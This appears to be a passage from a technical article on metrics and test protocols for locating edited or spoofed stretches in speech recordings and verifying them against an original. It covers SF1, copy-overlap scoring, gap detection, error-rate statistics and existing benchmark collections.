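misses(*τ*) = seconds of foreign sound at or above *τ* / all seconds of foreign sound

This raised the EER for the same scores from 12.8% to 30.4%. The increase is suspiciously large, because switching from 0.02-second frames to exact durations should matter only at the edges of an edit. When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt the detector, they got 15.6% by frames and 16.1% by duration. A small timing mismatch between scores and labels may explain part of the older 30.4% figure.

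Timing mistakes in the labels can also make a good detector score poorly. Xiao and colleagues noticed that two detectors trained on part of the PartialEdit collection located the ends of edits much less accurately than the starts. They compared the edited files with the unedited recordings and found that the sound matched up to the labeled start in 92% of files, but from the labeled end onwards in only 37%. After they corrected the labels and retrained the detectors, the EER fell from over 7% to about 1% or less.

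### SF1 and whole segments

A detector with a lower EER can find fewer of the altered stretches. On PartialSpoof, the version of Xiao and colleagues' method with the lowest EER, 4.9%, found 81% of the altered stretches with an IoU of at least 0.5. Another version had an EER of 5.0% and found 94%.

The segment score SF1, which Vu and colleagues introduced with their MIST collection, counts stretches instead of frames. Software calculates the IoU of every reported stretch with every true one, then pairs them off, starting with the highest IoU. A pair counts only if its IoU reaches a threshold *τ*, and each stretch can belong to only one pair. With *M* pairs, *R* reported stretches and *T* true ones:

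SF1@*τ* = 2*M* / (*R* + *T*)

The chunk map marks two stretches as unverified, and one of them matches the insertion exactly. Its SF1 at a threshold of 0.5 is 2 × 1/(2 + 1), or 0.67, compared with 0 for the all-verified map.

Vu and colleagues prefer SF1 to frame scores because it penalises fragmented detections. If software flags the insertion as five separate pieces of 0.08 seconds, the frame F1 is 0.89, but SF1 at 0.5 is 0 because no piece covers half of the insertion. This penalty makes sense for counting edits, but a listener would find the foreign word as easily from five marks close together as from one.

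SF1 can be unfair to chunk maps. The insertion in the worked clip happens to fall between two chunks. If the editor had inserted it one second later, it would have broken a chunk, and the map would have left 2.5 seconds around it unverified. That stretch's IoU with the insertion would be 0.2, so SF1 would drop from 0.67 to 0 even though the stretch would still contain the insertion.

*Speech Quality-Based Localization of Low-Quality Speech and Text-to-Speech Synthesis Artefacts* (2026) uses a more flexible rule with two limits. A reported stretch counts as relevant if a large enough share of it overlaps true events, and a true event counts as found if relevant stretches cover enough of it. With limits of 10% and 90% respectively, the 2.5-second stretch would be a correct detection. The tester would separately report how much genuine speech the map left unverified.

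The average SF1 for a collection also includes only clips with at least one altered stretch, so software could flag a word in every untouched clip without lowering its score. Vu and colleagues cover such clips with a separate measure, count accuracy, which is the share of clips where the number of reported stretches is exactly right. A system can have a high SF1 and a low count accuracy, although they say this is impossible. For example, a system that found all ten forged words in every clip and always added one false alarm would have an SF1 of 0.95 and a count accuracy of 0.

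### Source positions and gaps

The 55-minute jump in the worked clip doesn't affect any of these scores, because the sound on both sides of the jump is genuine. If the software behind the all-verified map found the start of the clip in the original and assumed that the rest followed without a break, it would place the last six seconds at 614 to 620 seconds of the original, almost 55 minutes too early. Its accuracy would still be 97.5%.

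The simplest measure of this mistake is the difference between the reported and the true source position at each moment of genuine sound. For this map, the median error is 0.5 seconds, but the mean is about 17 minutes. The share of genuine sound placed within a fixed tolerance of its true source position is more informative. With the 50-millisecond tolerance that Shan and Tsai used in their alignment tests, that share is 41%.

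Researchers who look for copied video have a score that combines labels and positions. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Comprehensive Dataset and Copy-overlap Aware Evaluation Protocol*, count a passage as found only where the reported and true passages overlap in both recordings. For a speech clip, their formulas become:

recall = (clip time found / true clip time) × (source time found / true source time)  
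precision = (clip time found / reported clip time) × (source time found / reported source time)

The all-verified map, with continuous positions, has a recall of 0.48, a precision of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.47. The chunk map, with correct positions, has a recall of 0.85, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.92.

The overlap has to be in both recordings at once. Suppose a clip contains two five-second quotes in reverse order, and a map assigns each quote to the other's place in the original. The map covers every second of the clip and every quoted second of the original, so separate scores for the two recordings would be perfect, but He and colleagues' score would be 0. *Video Similarity and Alignment Learning on Partial Video Copy Detection* (2021) uses a simpler rule that accepts a passage only if its IoU passes a threshold in both recordings.

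He and colleagues wanted their score to stay about the same whether software reports a passage as one piece or as several consecutive ones. That makes sense for copyright, but a break inside a quotation can be the most important part of a verification map. If an editor removes a quarter-second "not" from a ten-second quotation and the map shows one unbroken passage, the score is still 0.99.

Gaps therefore need their own score, based on the missing time, which is the time between two verified passages in the original minus the time between them in the clip. In the chunk map, one passage ends at 612 seconds in the original and 12.5 seconds in the clip. The next begins at 3,900 seconds in the original and 14 seconds in the clip. The missing time is 3,288 − 1.5, or 3,286.5 seconds, which is exactly right even though the map only narrows the cut's location to those 1.5 seconds of the clip.

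A tester could count a gap as found if its reported length is within 0.1 seconds of its true length and the cut lies in the stretch the map indicates. The tester should report the share of gaps found separately for each gap length, since an average could hide that a system finds every gap of several minutes but misses every deleted "not". The tester should also report the number of false gaps per hour of uncut speech.

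### False verification over many chunks

An error rate that seems tiny for one chunk adds up over a long recording. If software falsely verifies a foreign chunk with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false verification in *n* foreign chunks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An hour of foreign speech has 1,800 two-second chunks. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000 chunks, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 16%. To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 180,000. If the chunks overlap, with a new one starting every half-second, there are about four times as many and the chance rises to as much as 51%, although it will be lower if neighbouring chunks tend to fail together.

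The false-match rate must also be per chunk, not per comparison. Software that compares each chunk of an hour of sound with all 900 chunks of a half-hour speech makes 1.62 million comparisons. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, it would produce about 160 false matches.

Checking source positions can remove many accidental matches, which usually point to unrelated places in the original. One rule could be to verify a chunk only if it and a neighbouring chunk have consecutive source positions, but this would exclude quotations that contain only one complete chunk. The rule also can't detect a forged word inside an otherwise genuine chunk, because the chunk's position is still correct. A test therefore needs a separate false-verification rate for chunks that are mostly genuine.

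### What zero errors prove

Suppose a tester tries *N* independent foreign chunks and the software verifies none of them. Software with a true error rate of *p* would pass this test with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying side effects, uses it to explain why a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in a trial. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the software has to process 30,000 independent chunks without an error, or almost 17 hours of speech. Supporting a rate below 1 in 180,000 takes about 300 hours.

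Measuring an error rate takes more data than setting a limit on it. A talk at NIST (2015) recommends a test large enough to produce about 30 errors. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 300,000 trials. A count of 30 typically varies by about √30, or 5.5, so the measured rate would usually be within about 18% of the true one.

Both rules assume independent trials, a condition that the biometric testing standard from BSI (2006), the British standards body, states in the heading above them. Overlapping windows break it. Two windows that start 0.1 seconds apart share 95% of their sound, so a passage that confuses the software in one will probably do so in the other. If *m* windows come from one recording and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they are worth roughly this many independent trials:

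*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 600 windows and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 10.

None of Ono's 1.5 million windows produced a false verification, but the windows aren't independent, because only about 9,700 separate two-second chunks fit into the recordings. Counting those chunks limits the false verification rate to about 1 in 3,200, rather than the 1 in 500,000 that independent windows would give. At a rate of 1 in 3,200, an hour of foreign speech would have a 43% chance of a false verification. The manifest lookup probably keeps MerkleSpeech's true rate far lower.

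### A test protocol

A program can build the test clips from long recordings and save an edit list with the exact origin of every stretch. The list serves as the truth for every system. Xiao and colleagues insist that the truth must not depend on the detector, because two systems with different frame lengths would otherwise face different labels. The clips should cover the following conditions:

1. **Arbitrary cuts.** The program cuts at random samples, since cuts on chunk boundaries make the task too easy.
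2. **Short quotations.** Lengths run from half a second to 20 seconds, with separate results for each.
3. **Sound from the same speaker.** Insertions and replacements come from other recordings of the speaker and from a clone of the voice. Sound copied from elsewhere in the original also belongs in the test, but it isn't foreign, and a good map gives its true source position.
4. **Deletions and reordering.** Deletions start at a tenth of a second. Some clips contain sentences that the speaker says more than once, so the words alone don't reveal the right position.
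5. **Two originals.** Some clips join two speeches, and others have no counterpart in the archive. In *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2023), most of the videos had no match.
6. **Compression before and after the edit.** Compressing an edited clip imitates an upload. Compressing, editing and compressing again imitates someone who downloads a clip, changes it and reposts it.

Untouched clips should go through the same compression as the edited ones, because otherwise software could learn to treat compression as a sign of editing. Some encoders add a few hundredths of a second of silence at the start, so the tester has to shift the edit list to match.

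For neural editors, the tester also has to decide before the test whether to flag unchanged words that the editor has rebuilt, or else keep two sets of labels. The survey by Zhang and colleagues leaves this decision to the application. The tester should set thresholds on separate recordings with different speakers, then keep them fixed for every condition.

The rule of three also gives a minimum sample size for each test condition. If the software catches all of 300 forged words from independent recordings, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such words. Two hundred forgeries from the same speech would be much weaker evidence than 200 from independent recordings.

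### What existing benchmarks cover

Existing collections cover parts of this protocol, mostly replaced words.

| Collection or test | What it covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | Stretches swapped between real and synthetic speech of one speaker | Deletions and reordering |
| LlamaPartialSpoof | Real, fully fake and partly fake speech, with several kinds of join | Scores for source position |
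| Half-Truth test set | 9,072 partly fake recordings in Chinese | Untouched recordings |
| MIST | One to three replaced words in six languages | Deletions and insertions |
| PartialEdit | Words replaced by neural editors | Deletions and insertions |
| Lei and colleagues | Insertion, deletion and replacement, with an original and compression | Reordering and several edits in one clip |
| MerkleSpeech | Joins between two originals | Cuts inside a chunk |

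According to *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (2026), one part of the LlamaPartialSpoof collection joins audio with cross-fades, and the other uses plain cuts or overlapping sound. The difference matters because these joins leave different traces.

Lei and colleagues' tests come closest to verification against an original, but they score only one verdict per clip. The video collection by He and colleagues, unlike the speech collections, gives start and end times in both videos for more than 280,000 copied passages. People made these copies for their own purposes, so the edits are realistic, but annotators needed about 20,000 hours to label them. A speech version would take much less labeling work if a program made the edits, because the edit list would already contain every source position. The program's cuts would be less realistic than a human editor's,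 so the collection would also need some real broadcast clips that people had traced to their sources by hand.
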